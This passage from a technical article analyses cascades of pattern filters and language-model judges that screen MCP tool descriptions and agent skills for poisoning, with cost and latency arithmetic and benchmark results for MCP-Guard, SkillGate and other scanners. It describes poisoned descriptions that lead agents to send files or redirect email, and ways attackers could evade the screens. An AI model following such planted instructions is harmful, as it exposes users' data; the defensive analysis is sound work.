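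Parallel calls look by far the fastest, but real calls vary in length and the session has to wait for the slowest. Suppose 95 per cent of single calls finish within three seconds. The chance that all 58 do is 0.95 to the power of 58, or 5 per cent, so 19 sessions in 20 wait longer than three seconds. The median session waits as long as a call at the 98.8th percentile. To start 95 per cent of sessions within some time limit, the operator needs a judge that answers 99.9 per cent of single calls within it. (The sum treats the calls as independent. In practice, a busy provider slows many of them at once, which makes the typical session somewhat better and the bad moments worse.)

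Running all the calls in parallel also needs a lot of capacity. A million sessions a day is about 12 a second. At 58 calls per session, that averages 670 calls a second, and more at busy hours. Providers limit how many requests a customer can send, and calls above the limit have to queue, which makes the slowest call take even longer.

### The chance that at least one tool needs the judge

A cascade should shorten the wait, because the first-stage filter clears most tools in about a millisecond. Let e be the escalation rate. One tool avoids the judge with probability 1 − e. If the tools are independent of each other, all n avoid it with probability (1 − e)^n, so the chance that at least one goes to the judge is

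1 − (1 − e)^n

| Escalation rate | 5 tools | 20 tools | 58 tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 44% |
| 27% | 79% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The average delay per tool is a misleading guide to how long sessions wait. With a judge that takes two seconds and an escalation rate of 1 per cent, the average is 21 milliseconds per tool, but 44 per cent of sessions with 58 tools wait at least two seconds. At an escalation rate of 27 per cent, the average is about half a second, but practically every session with 20 tools waits at least two seconds, even if all the judge's calls run in parallel. To keep the share of waiting sessions down to 5 per cent with 58 tools, the filter could escalate no more than about one tool in 1,100.

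Independence is a strong assumption. Tools on one server usually have the same author and subject, so a filter that flags one will often flag the others. At the extreme, if either all of a server's tools go to the judge or none do, Anthropic's example behaves like five items instead of 58, and a 1 per cent escalation rate delays only 5 per cent of sessions. The true figure for such a list lies between 5 and 44 per cent.

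The list also changes little from day to day, and a rule-based filter treats the same text the same way each time, so without stored verdicts the 44 per cent would be largely the same people every morning. If verdicts are stored, a session has to wait only for text that nobody has reviewed yet. By the registry estimate, between 0.2 and 4.9 per cent of servers change on a given day, so someone with five servers would meet changed text on between 1 and 22 days in every hundred. On a shared gateway, only the first user to meet the changed text has to wait.

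### What the agent may do in the meantime

A gateway that withholds a tool list until the verdict arrives delays the list just as a slow server would, and agents already have rules for slow servers. Codex holds up the first turn for servers that the user has marked as required. Since version 0.151.0, in August 2026, the rest load in the background and their tools become available from the next turn, according to Vaughan. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists several limits. In many setups the first turn waits up to two seconds for the servers that need to be ready. An optional setting makes startup wait up to five seconds, and a connection attempt fails after 30 seconds by default. A verdict that takes three seconds would therefore often arrive too late for the first turn.

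Blocking everything until the verdict arrives exposes the user only to the judge's mistakes, but if the judge's provider has an outage, nobody with an unreviewed tool can work. An operator can let tools through after a time limit, but that gives attackers a reason to write descriptions too long for the judge to review in time.

Starting with only the approved tools gives the same protection, since the model never sees the unreviewed text, and the user can begin at once. But the first task may need a missing tool. Anthropic warns that Claude can fall back on its built-in tools when a server is unavailable, so a user might get a worse answer without knowing why. Adding tools later can also raise costs, because tool definitions are part of the opening text that gets the prompt-caching discount. Model Context Protocol's guidance for developers warns that changing them mid-conversation loses the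 discount, which can cost more than leaving the tools out had saved.

When a tool's description changes, a gateway can keep offering the old, approved version. PayPal's gateway already gives agents definitions from its own store, where they last up to 24 hours, instead of fetching them from the servers each time. A judge that reviewed definitions before they entered such a store would keep every unreviewed edit away from the agent without delaying anyone. Some calls would fail, because the server might no longer accept the old arguments.

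Background review is the most convenient option for the user and the least safe, because the agent gets all the tools immediately, while the judge is still reading their descriptions. A poisoned description takes effect as soon as the agent's model reads it, and a model's turn takes from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, about as long as the judge needs. The agent may therefore follow the description's instructions and send a file before the judge finishes. Removing the tool then doesn't get the file back, and the instructions may remain in the conversation.

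For a large service, the exposure can still be small. Suppose that one in a hundred of the million daily sessions uses a server whose developer has just released a poisoned version. About seven such sessions start every minute. If the judge takes two seconds and the gateway then blocks the tool for everyone, on average less than one new session gets the poisoned text before the block. If the review spends an hour in a queue, more than 400 do. Sessions already open at release would add to both figures. A company singled out for attack can take little reassurance from these averages, because the first session may be the only one that matters.

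A compromise is to let the agent read and think during the review while the gateway holds its tool calls. The gateway has to hold calls to every server, because a poisoned description on one server can lead the agent to misuse another server's tools. Even then, a coding agent can usually run commands on the user's machine through a built-in tool, and those commands don't pass through the gateway.

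### When tools change during a session

In the current version of the protocol, from July 2026, a server doesn't have to offer notices of tool changes, and a client receives them only if it opens a long-lived request and asks for them, according to Model Context Protocol. Without a notice, the client should fetch the list again the next time it needs it after the freshness time has run out. The specification advises against fetching the list automatically each time that period ends. If the new fetch fails, Model Context Protocol allows the client to keep using the old list, which does no harm if the judge has approved it.

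Some clients have ignored notices that a server's tool list has changed. In *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the coding agent Cursor, users complain that Cursor doesn't act on these notices mid-session. They also explain why honest servers need the notices. One common design offers only a login tool at first and adds the user's own tools after login, so a review done only at startup would cover a single tool.

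A gateway doesn't need the notices for security, since it can compare fingerprints every time it forwards a tool list. But the notices can reduce delay, because they let the gateway have changed text judged before an agent asks for it.

Long lists cause a smaller problem because a server can send them in pages, each with its own freshness time, and the specification doesn't guarantee that pages fetched at different times are consistent with each other. A gateway that judges each tool separately can ignore this, but one that judges the list as a whole should fetch it again from the first page.

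### Loading tools on demand

Several agents now leave most tool definitions out of the model's context and let the model search for them. Claude Code does this by default, and Codex has done so since version 0.142.2, as Vaughan reports. GitHub's Copilot agent for the terminal switches to searching once a user has more than about 30 tools. According to GitHub's documentation, the first search for a tool adds one exchange with the model, and the definition then stays loaded for the rest of the conversation. In Anthropic's example, a search loads three to five tools totaling about 3,000 tokens, and the starting context shrinks from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

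When agents search for tools, the judge can skip any tools they don't look up, because a description that the model never loads can't influence it. Reading 3,000 tokens costs $0.006, or $6,000 a day for a million daily sessions with one search each, even without stored verdicts. The judge still has to check whatever the model sees before searching. In GitHub's design, that includes the fact that other tools exist and roughly what they do, so a poisoned summary could influence the model at that stage. Attackers can also exploit the search itself, which matches requests against names, descriptions and parameters, so a description stuffed with popular search terms will end up in more sessions.

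The delay moves from startup to the first use of each tool. PayPal's searches took a median of 440 milliseconds and a mean of 572 over a day of 1,921 requests. One in twenty took longer than 936 milliseconds, although the design called for 95 per cent to finish within 500. A two-second judge would make a typical search more than five times as long. But the judge has fewer tools to review, so with five results and a 1 per cent escalation rate, the chance that it delays a search is 5 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for 58 tools at startup. Over four searches that each return different tools, the chance of at least one delay is 18 per cent. Someone chatting with an agent might notice a two-second delay, but someone who has given it a ten-minute task probably won't.

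A gateway can often avoid even this delay by having the judge start on all the deferred tools when the session opens, and releasing each definition to the search tool once it passes. Many verdicts will be ready in time, because the agent needs at least one exchange with the model before it can search, and the user usually has to type something first. The judge then also reads tools that nobody uses. This is affordable with stored verdicts, but without them the operator again pays the full $0.11 a session.

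### Where a verdict on a single tool isn't enough

Different users often get different lists from the same server. As Morrow describes, GitHub's server uses each user's settings and permissions to build a new list for every request. With one common kind of access token, it hides the tools that the token doesn't permit. Verdicts on individual tools work well here because a user with 12 tools and a user with 40 receive the same text for the tools they share, so the same fingerprints match. A single fingerprint for the whole list works less well, since five optional groups of tools make 31 possible lists. Morrow's experience suggests that far fewer turn up in practice, because most people never changed the default settings.

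Stored verdicts can't be reused when a tool description's wording varies. If a server writes the user's name or the projects they can open into a description, each user's version has a different fingerprint and needs a separate review. Including the current time forces a new review at each fetch, and a hostile developer could do this deliberately to run up the bill. Limiting how many new versions of a tool one server can submit each day is safer than having the gateway blank out the varying words before computing the fingerprint, because an attacker would put instructions in the blanked-out words.

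Attacks that work through several tools are harder to catch. In the Invariant Labs experiment, the fake addition tool's description openly included an instruction to redirect email, so a judge could have caught the attack by reading just that description. But suppose a company's own invoicing tool includes an instruction to look up the customer's address before sending, and a tool from an outside server is described as returning any customer's verified address. Neither description looks suspicious alone. A judge that reads both can at least notice that the outside tool would replace the company's own address book.

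Developers cause a mild version of this by accident. Morrow warns that tuning a tool's description in isolation can lead the model to choose that tool for every call, including calls meant for other tools, and recommends testing tools together. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* raises the possibility that tools with overlapping functions will interfere with one another. An attacker could try to divert calls from other tools by describing a tool as the preferred choice for all email.

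Catching this requires judging the whole list together. A registry can't do that in advance, because the 64,611 servers in the earlier estimate form about 2.1 billion pairs. A gateway can, because it receives the actual combination, but the verdict applies only to that combination. When one tool changes, the judge has to read all 55,000 tokens again. The protocol now advises servers to send their tools in a stable order, but a gateway should sort them anyway so that a change of order doesn't look like a new list. A company that gives all its employees the same servers would pay for each version of the list once. A public service whose users mix servers freely would see few exact repeats, so its bill would rise back towards $110,000 a day.

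A cheaper arrangement uses two reviews. The judge first reads each tool in full, separately from the others, and the gateway stores the verdicts. The judge then reads a shortened version of each combination, looking only for tools that interfere with one another. Atlassian's compressor, at its moderate setting, reduces GitHub's 94 tools from 17,600 tokens to 3,300. At the same ratio, the 55,000-token list would shrink to about 10,300, which the judge could read in a second for two cents. If each of the million sessions had a different combination, the second review would still cost about $20,600 a day. It would also miss an attack that relied on the omitted sentences.

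## The arithmetic of sending only suspicious items to the judge

The money a cascade saves is easy to calculate, but the cascade also keeps some poisoned tools from reaching the judge, and those misses are harder to see from a bill.

### Cost, delay and the break-even point

Let c1 be the cost of running the filter on one tool, c2 the cost of one call to the judge, and e the escalation rate. Every tool goes through the filter and a share e of them also goes to the judge, so the average cost per tool is

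C = c1 + e × c2

The mean delay has the same form, with t1 and t2 for the time each check takes:

D = t1 + e × t2

The earlier average of 21 milliseconds per tool came from this formula.

Without a filter, each tool costs c2. The cascade is cheaper only if c1 + e × c2 is less than c2, which means

c1 < (1 − e) × c2

The filter saves money only if it costs less than the judge calls it avoids. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) derives the same condition for a cheap language model in front of an expensive one. Pattern rules cost practically nothing, so they save money if they clear any tools. A small language model at a twentieth of the judge's price saves money if it escalates fewer than 95 per cent of tools, but it may not save time. If the small model takes one second and the judge two, using both is faster on average than using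 the judge alone only when fewer than 50 per cent of tools are escalated, and each escalated tool takes three seconds instead of two.

The c2 in the formula is the average cost of judging the tools the filter escalates, whose descriptions may be longer than most. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which 2 per cent of requests go to a model 25 times as expensive. The saving is 17-fold if all requests are equally long, but only 1.5-fold if the escalated ones are 100 times as long as the rest. Rules probably escalate long descriptions more often, since there is more text for a pattern to match. For tools the effect is small, because a longer description adds little to the price of a review, as in the registry estimate.

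A cascade can also have more than two stages. Hou and Yang (2026), in *SkillSieve*, built one with three for agent skills, which are usually much longer than tool descriptions. Their cost formula is

C = c1 + p2 × (c2 + p3 × c3)

where p2 is the share of skills that reach the second stage and p3 the share of those that go on to the third. The rules in the first stage use no tokens and pass on 14 per cent. A skill that gets past them costs about four cents on average, so the mean over all skills is 0.6 cents, or $297 for a registry of 49,592. Having a single model read every skill would cost $496 by their estimate. Escalating only one skill in seven therefore saves just 40 per cent, because the later stages (four separate questions to one model, then a jury of three others) cost four times as much per skill as a single reading.

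With three stages, the break-even test for neighbouring stages can mislead. In another example from Elbakoury and colleagues, the stages cost 1, 2 and 100 units, and the first settles only 10 per cent of the items. Removing the first stage raises the average cost from 12.8 units to 22, because the second stage can't settle those same items and would send them to the third. The test counts only the 0.2 units of second-stage work that the first stage avoids, so spending 1 unit on it looks like a waste.

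Once the filter is cheap enough, the judge accounts for almost all the remaining cost. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports this for a cascade that screens conversations for attempts to get round a model's safeguards. If e is the share of items escalated to the judge, the judge accounts for more of the total cost than the filter when one call to it costs more than 1/e runs of the filter. At an escalation rate of 5 per cent, that is 20 runs, and the mid-range judge costs exactly 20 times as much as the small model. An operator using that pair who escalates less than 5 per cent of items therefore spends more on the filter than on the judge, and can save little more by escalating even fewer.

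### Which mistakes are final

Filters differ in what they do with a match, and this decides which of their mistakes the judge can correct.

Some systems block any tool that matches a suspicious pattern. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose first stage stops the review as soon as it finds a high-risk pattern. An attack that matches nothing still goes to the judge, but a harmless tool that matches is blocked without reaching it. In a registry, this avoids few calls to the judge, because nearly all tools are harmless and most match nothing. With the 93 patterns from the laptop test and the catalogue of 10,000 tools, 100 of them poisoned, blocking on a match would avoid about 660 calls, but about 600 of those would be for harmless tools blocked by mistake.

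Other filters, such as the skill scanner in *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), clear everything that doesn't match. The judge then reads only the 660 matches and can release the harmless ones, but the 39 poisoned tools without a match go straight to users.

A filter can also score each item, decide the high and low scorers itself and send the rest to the judge. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such a design with two thresholds, where a wider middle band means more calls to a language model. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) applied this design to the steps that coding agents take. Their rules decided a step if its confidence score for being bad was at least 0.80 or at most 0.40, and left 25.8 per cent of steps to the judge.

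| What the filter does | What the judge reads | Filter mistakes that are final |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks on a match | Everything without a match | False alarms |
| Clears everything without a match | The matches | Missed attacks |
| Escalates a middle band | The uncertain scores | Missed attacks at the low end, false alarms at the high end |

Hou and Yang tried two shortcuts. In the first, a small classifier gave the verdict on skills that were almost certainly malicious, without any language model. On their benchmark this cut the number of skills that later stages had to handle from 161 to 109, with two more false alarms and no extra misses. They dropped the second shortcut, for skills that looked clearly harmless, because at every threshold it missed attacks by authors who were absent from the training data. The first shortcut would save much less in a real registry, because most of the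 52 skills it settled were malicious, and malicious skills are rarer there than in the benchmark, where they make up 55 of 390.

### The filter's recall is a ceiling

When a filter clears everything it doesn't flag, the cascade catches a poisoned tool only if the filter flags it and the judge then recognises it:

overall recall = filter's recall × judge's recall on what reaches it

The judge can't catch attacks that the filter doesn't send it, so overall recall can't exceed the filter's. The 93 patterns catch 61 per cent of attacks. If the judge recognises 90 per cent of the attacks it reads, overall recall is 55 per cent. A judge that recognises 99 per cent would raise this to 60 per cent, while keeping the original judge and using a filter that catches 90 per cent would raise it to 81 per cent.

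The formula is older than language models. In the early 2000s, Viola and Jones built a face detector that examined many small windows in each image, nearly all of them without a face. Its first stage checked two simple brightness patterns, which took about 60 processor instructions, and was tuned to pass every face and half of the other windows. Later stages ran more checks on the windows that remained. In a small experiment, a cascade of ten stages was about as accurate as a single classifier of the same total size and nearly ten times as fast. Viola and Jones multiplied the stages' detection rates, as above, so ten stages that each keep 99 per cent of the faces together keep only 90 per cent. False-positive rates multiply too, so if each stage wrongly passes 30 per cent of the non-faces that reach it, about six in a million pass all ten.

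Newer experiments show how much a weak first stage can miss. In *WebOverlay* (2026), a lightweight detector for pop-ups that cover web pages halved the main model's work but discarded about a third of the real pop-ups. The paper recommends running the main model on everything except at peak load. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested filters on web traffic, with a fast model called Jev as the second stage. One test used path traversal, an attack that tries to reach files outside a website's public folder, and kept it out of the training data. Jev alone flagged 99 per cent of these attacks. When a simple model of short text fragments went first and forwarded a fifth of all traffic, the cascade flagged 19 per cent. With a first stage of rules built without any attack data, the cascade flagged 97 per cent, but it flagged only 29 per cent of attacks that bypass a login, most of which the rules classed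 as ordinary traffic.

The safest response is to set the filter's threshold low and accept more calls to the judge. Hou and Yang did this because later stages cannot recover a skill the first has discarded. The lowest score of any malicious skill in their benchmark was 0.35, so they escalated everything from 0.3 upwards. The first stage's perfect recall on those 55 malicious skills is therefore partly a result of choosing the threshold to fit them. Even on fresh data, catching 55 out of 55 would be compatible with missing about one attack in twenty. Later stages can also miss attacks. Hou and Yang's jury removed 23 of the remaining 28 false alarms but also cleared three malicious skills. An attacker who knows the filter can word a description to avoid its patterns, which lowers its recall further.

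### Harmless text sets the bill

The escalation rate combines two groups of tools. If m is the share of tools that are malicious,

e = m × filter's recall + (1 − m) × filter's false-positive rate

When m is tiny, the first term is close to zero, so the escalation rate is close to the false-positive rate. Viola and Jones made the same observation about face detection, where few of an image's windows contain a face. Felicia and colleagues varied the share of agent runs that went wrong from 1 to 20 per cent, and their escalation rate rose only from 25.1 to 26.9 per cent.

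A budget based on a benchmark full of attacks can therefore be far too high. The 93 patterns flagged 44 per cent of the items in the laptop test, but would flag only 6.6 per cent of a catalogue in which one tool in a hundred is poisoned.

The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless text the filter checks. Hou and Yang wrote their rules for one registry's skills, then tried them on 52 packages for Feishu, a workplace app from ByteDance. The share escalated to the second stage rose from 14 to 27 per cent, and that stage judged 13 of the 14 flagged packages safe. Ordinary timestamps set off a rule about delayed attacks, and long web addresses looked like encoded text. One email package matched a rule because its security advice quoted a typical attack. An operator who connects a new kind of server could likewise see the judge's bill double without any attacks.

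### Ten poisoned tools among 10,000

In an invented example that uses these formulas, a registry has 10,000 tools, of which 10 are poisoned. The judge flags 90 per cent of the poisoned tools it reads and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each call to the judge costs 0.295 cents, the mid-range figure from the registry estimate, and the filter is free.

The looser filter catches 90 per cent of poisoned tools and flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. It sends the judge 9 of the 10 poisoned tools and 999 of the 9,990 harmless ones, for a total of 1,008 calls. The judge correctly flags 90 per cent of the 9, or 8.1 on average, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999, or about 10. The stricter filter flags only 1 per cent of harmless tools but catches 60 per cent of poisoned ones.

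| | No filter | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calls to the judge | 10,000 | 1,008 | 106 |
| Judge's bill | $29.54 | $2.98 | $0.31 |
| Poisoned tools caught | 9.0 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Poisoned tools missed | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| False alarms | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Precision | 8% | 45% | 84% |

The stricter filter costs the least and has the best precision, but it lets through almost half of the attacks. Compared with the looser filter, it saves $2.67 and misses 2.7 more poisoned tools, or about a dollar saved per extra miss. Few operators would value catching a poisoned tool in a public registry at so little. Going from no filter to the looser one saves $26.56 and misses 0.9 more poisoned tools, or about $30 per extra miss.

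The case for a filter is stronger when people have to check the judge's flags. At the earlier rate of five minutes per flag and $50 an hour, clearing the false alarms costs $416 without a filter and $42 with the looser one. That $374 saving is 14 times the saving on the judge. With this labor included, having the judge read everything costs about $450 for each extra poisoned tool it catches. An operator who expects a poisoned tool to do more than $450 of damage should still do without the filter.

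But the drop from 100 false alarms to 10 depends on the filter and the judge making unrelated mistakes. They may well make the same ones, since a harmless tool whose description quotes an attack could trigger both. If all 100 harmless tools that the judge wrongly flags also match the filter's patterns, the cascade keeps every false alarm, its precision falls from 45 to 7.5 per cent, and it no longer saves people's time. *Agentic Security* (2026) makes this point about cascades whose stages use the same model with different prompts, calling such a pair "one detector with extra latency". Viola and Jones found that the non-faces that got past their first stage were harder than average for the later stages. An operator should therefore measure the judge's error rates on the tools that the filter escalates, not on a random sample.

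### Sending only the suspicious part

A pattern-matching filter locates each match, so it can send the judge an excerpt instead of the whole text. In SkillGate, for example, an excerpt extends 500 characters to either side of the match, for a total of about 1,000 characters, or 250 tokens.

At the mid-range prices, such an excerpt cuts the cost of judging a 5,000-token skill from 1.2 cents to 0.25 cents. It saves only about 15 per cent on a 477-token tool and nothing on a 100-token tool, which fits inside the excerpt. Excerpts therefore save much more on skills than on tool descriptions.

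Excerpts can also leave out the attack. A pattern may match a harmless code sample near the top of a file and miss a malicious instruction written in ordinary words near the bottom. An attacker can split an instruction between two distant paragraphs. Even when the excerpt contains the relevant sentence, the judge may lack the context to interpret it. An instruction to upload a file is normal in a backup tool but suspicious in a calculator, so each excerpt should at least come with the tool's name and stated purpose. Missing context can also cause false alarms. The Feishu email package quoted an attack as an example of what to block, and an excerpt that left out the surrounding advice would contain little besides the attack.

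Sending the judge only excerpts multiplies overall recall by a third factor, the share of flagged attacks whose telltale text falls inside the excerpt. If that share is 95 per cent, the looser filter's overall recall drops from 81 to 77 per cent.

### When a second opinion is worth paying for

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) applied cascades to reduce the cost of using language models. Each question goes to a cheap model first, and a small scoring model estimates whether the answer is reliable. If the score is too low, the question goes to a more expensive model. On a set of headlines about the price of gold, a cascade of three models cost 80 per cent less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5 per cent more accurate, because the cheap models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong.

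A low score alone does not justify escalating an item, however. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proved that the best rule is to call the second model when the expected reduction in errors is worth more than the call. The first model's confidence is a good substitute for that estimate if the second model is about equally reliable on everything. It fails if the second model is good at only some kinds of item, if the correct answers are doubtful, or if the items have changed since training. All three can happen with tool descriptions. A judge may detect one family of attacks well and another badly, and people can disagree about whether a tool that collects a lot of data is malicious. In such cases, the filter sends the judge uncertain items on which the judge does no better than the filter.

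This also limits how many stages are useful. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) compared cascades drawn from a pool of eight language models on five benchmarks of questions and programming tasks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest. Low confidence often meant that a question was hard for every model, so passing it to another model only added to the cost.

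Accuracy is a poor measure for a registry. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of grading answers against a list of criteria, putting a fast model in front of the best judge cut the cost to between 16 and 48 per cent of the original on six sets of tasks, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. But if one tool in a thousand is poisoned, a reviewer that approved every tool would be 99.9 per cent accurate, so a loss of 0.2 points could include every attack in the registry.

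## Benchmark experiments on two cascades

Two research teams have published tests of complete cascades in enough detail to show what the judge adds to the cheaper stages. MCP-Guard, from 2025, reviews tool descriptions, but its judges are mostly models from 2023 and 2024. SkillGate, from July 2026, uses a recent model as its judge but reviews agent skills rather than tool descriptions.

### How MCP-Guard works

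MCP-Guard is a gateway with three stages. The first stage uses pattern rules, which Xing and colleagues grouped into seven detectors. One looks for database commands, another for the paths of sensitive files such as login keys, and another for an `<IMPORTANT>` tag, which can introduce hidden instructions.

Six of the detectors caught 98.6 per cent of attacks on average when the team tested each one separately on the kind of attack it targets. On a mixed test set, the patterns together caught only 38.9 per cent, partly because the team had deliberately made them stricter. An earlier choice of keywords missed few attacks but matched many harmless tools, and a high-risk match blocks a tool outright.

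Text without a high-risk match goes to a small classifier, which gives it a probability of being malicious. The team built the classifier by fine-tuning E5, an open model that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, on labelled examples of attacks and harmless descriptions. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 65.37 to 96.01 per cent.

The judge is a general language model with a short instruction to answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". If it answers "unsure", the tool description counts as malicious when the classifier's probability is above a threshold such as 0.45.

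GPT-4 wrote many of the attacks in the team's collection. Others came from public lists of malicious commands and database queries, or were variations on the metadata of real tools. The full collection has 70,448 attacks, but 68,172 of them are jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its safeguards, and the team generated these by combining 38 templates with a list of instructions. The experiments used a smaller set of 2,153 attacks and 3,105 harmless tool descriptions, with 80 per cent for training the classifier and 20 per cent for testing. The published percentages fit a test set of 432 attacks and 621 harmless descriptions, which gives these counts:

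| Arrangement | Attacks caught, of 432 | False alarms, of 621 | Mean time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patterns | 168 | 4 | 1.79 ms |
| Classifier | 404 | 14 | 55 ms |
| Patterns and classifier | 406 | 17 | 49 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 419 | 36 | 788 ms |
| All three stages, with GPT-4o-mini | 430 | 40 | 506 ms |
| All three stages, with Llama 3 (8B) | 427 | 36 | 91 ms |
| All three stages, with Llama 2 (13B) | 425 | 259 | 233 ms |

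### What the judge added

Xing and colleagues present the cascade as an improvement on using a judge alone, and with GPT-4o-mini it is. The full cascade took 506 milliseconds, compared with 788 for the judge alone, and caught 11 more attacks but raised four more false alarms. An operator deciding whether to pay for a judge, however, should compare the full cascade with just the patterns and classifier, which need no general language model. Those two stages were 95.92 per cent accurate and took 49 milliseconds. Adding GPT-4o-mini raised accuracy to 96.01 per cent, or one fewer mistake in 1,053 items, and made the average review ten times as long.

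The judge caught 24 more attacks but raised 23 more false alarms. Recall rose from 93.98 to 99.54 per cent, while precision fell from 95.98 to 91.49 per cent.

That looks like a good trade in a test set where 41 per cent of items are malicious. In the earlier example of a registry with 10 poisoned tools among 10,000, the same rates would mean about 0.6 more poisoned tools caught and 370 more false alarms. At five minutes each and $50 an hour, clearing those false alarms would cost about $1,540, or $2,800 for each extra poisoned tool caught, which a bank might pay but a volunteer registry couldn't.

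Most of the other judges made the system less accurate. The full cascade's accuracy averaged 89.63 per cent across the eight judges tested, about six points below that of the patterns and classifier alone. Only GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 raised accuracy, and Llama 2 lowered it to 74.74 per cent. All eight raised recall and lowered precision. A current model would probably raise fewer false alarms, but it would have few errors to correct on this test, because the patterns and classifier made only 43.

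The team timed the two cheap stages on a server with one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The stages took 49 milliseconds per item, so they would process the 581,499 tools in the registry estimate in about eight hours. If such a server costs 50 cents an hour, that comes to $4, compared with $1,165 for a mid-range judge giving five-token verdicts.

### How often MCP-Guard called the judge

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the average timings suggest that the cascade escalated about 58 per cent of the items. The full cascade takes 506 milliseconds, the first two stages take 49 and a call to the judge takes 788, so the estimate is (506 − 49) / 788. It assumes that the judge takes as long on escalated items as on others. The timings for DeepSeek's chat model also give 58 per cent. The choice of judge shouldn't affect what the earlier stages escalate, but the timings for the six models that ran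 on the team's own server give anything from 12 to 60 per cent.

The false alarms give a firmer lower limit on how many descriptions reached the judge. The cascade raised 36 false alarms with Llama 3 as the judge and 259 with Llama 2, while the first two stages stayed the same. At least 223 harmless descriptions must therefore have reached the judge, which is 36 per cent of the harmless ones and 21 per cent of the whole test set.

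In a later version of the paper, Xing and colleagues state that over 90 per cent of traffic skips the judge. They describe a narrow gate that sends the judge only items with a classifier probability close to one half, for example between 0.45 and 0.55. The published tests can't have used this gate. If the judge had read at most 10 per cent of items, the average time with GPT-4o-mini would have been no more than about 128 milliseconds, and changing the judge could have altered no more than 105 verdicts. The later version repeats the old timings of 506 and 788 milliseconds, so those timings don't measure the narrow gate. Xing and colleagues also put the average overhead for most traffic at under a millisecond, although the patterns alone took 1.79 milliseconds and the classifier took 55. The abstract of the July 2026 version still gives the classifier's accuracy as 96.01 per cent.

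If a gateway sends 36 per cent of harmless tools to the judge, a user with five tools would wait for it in 89 per cent of sessions. At 10 per cent, the user would wait in 41 per cent of sessions. Both results treat the tools as independent, as before, and assume that the gateway doesn't store verdicts.

The full cascade with TinyLlama, the judge with the lowest recall, raised 155 false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the design. TinyLlama raised 40 on its own, and the patterns and classifier raised 17, so together they should have raised at most 57. Some of the gap may come from randomness, because the team set the judges to vary their answers, and some may come from the way the cascade handles "unsure".

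An operator could call the judge far less often by sending it only the tools that the patterns or the classifier flag. About 2.7 per cent of harmless tools would then reach it. With GPT-4o-mini's error rates, overall recall would be 91 per cent, and the false-positive rate would fall to 0.16 per cent if the judge's mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's. In the registry of 10,000 tools, this design would catch 9.1 of the 10 poisoned tools with about 16 false alarms. The published arrangement would catch 9.95 with about 640 false alarms. The team's results don't cover this design, and there would be more false alarms if the judge and the classifier tended to make the same mistakes.

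### Three other scanners on the same test

Xing and colleagues also ran three existing scanners on their test data, all with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. MCP-Scan, from Invariant Labs, checks stored metadata and monitors live traffic. SafeMCP checks against a list of approved items and a set of patterns, then runs two models that detect harmful content. MCP-Shield applies rules, then an optional language-model pass.

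| Scanner | Mean time | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MCP-Guard | 506 ms | 99.54% | 91.49% |
| MCP-Scan | 613 ms | 85.65% | 99.73% |
| SafeMCP | 2,293 ms | 98.05% | 66.94% |
| MCP-Shield | 6,212 ms | 93.50% | 46.70% |

MCP-Guard has the highest recall and the shortest time, but MCP-Scan may suit a public registry better. MCP-Scan's precision corresponds to one false alarm among the 621 harmless descriptions. In the registry example, it would catch 8.6 of the 10 poisoned tools and, at that false-alarm rate, raise about 16 false alarms. The true rate could be several times higher, however, because one false alarm is too few to estimate it reliably.

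The comparison also favours MCP-Guard, whose classifier was trained on attacks from the same collection. The team also counted every "suspicious" verdict as malicious, which penalises scanners that use the word for a mild warning. The timings are more useful than the accuracy figures here. At 6.2 seconds per description, MCP-Shield would take about six minutes to check Anthropic's 58 tools one after another.

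### SkillGate: patterns, excerpts and a recent judge

SkillGate reviews a skill when a user installs it or when a server delivers it to the agent. Yang and colleagues gave it 530 patterns. They derived 428 from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and took the other 102 from Sigma, a shared format for security rules. Some patterns match commands that decode and run hidden text, while others match files that store cloud passwords, or clusters of invisible characters.

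For each skill with a match, SkillGate sends up to 20 excerpts to GPT-5.4-mini, with a maximum of 8,000 characters. The package's name, file path and other details come first, to give the judge some context the excerpts lack. The judge returns "safe", "suspicious" or "malicious" with a confidence score, and SkillGate blocks the skill if the result is "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.7. In less certain cases, SkillGate quarantines the skill or issues a warning.

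The test set contained 1,650 skills, with 1,500 harmless ones from public repositories and 150 malicious ones written by hand. SkillGate made 540 calls to the judge. Its recall was 0.769, its precision 0.875 and its false-positive rate 1.13 per cent. Yang and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately. The counts for setups with a judge are rounded averages over three runs.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught, of 150 | False alarms, of 1,500 | Calls to the judge |
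|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patterns alone | 135 | 406 | 0 |
| Judge reads every whole file | 121 | 26 | 1,650 |
| SkillGate, up to 5 excerpts | 114 | 20 | 540 |
| SkillGate, up to 20 excerpts | 115 | 17 | 540 |

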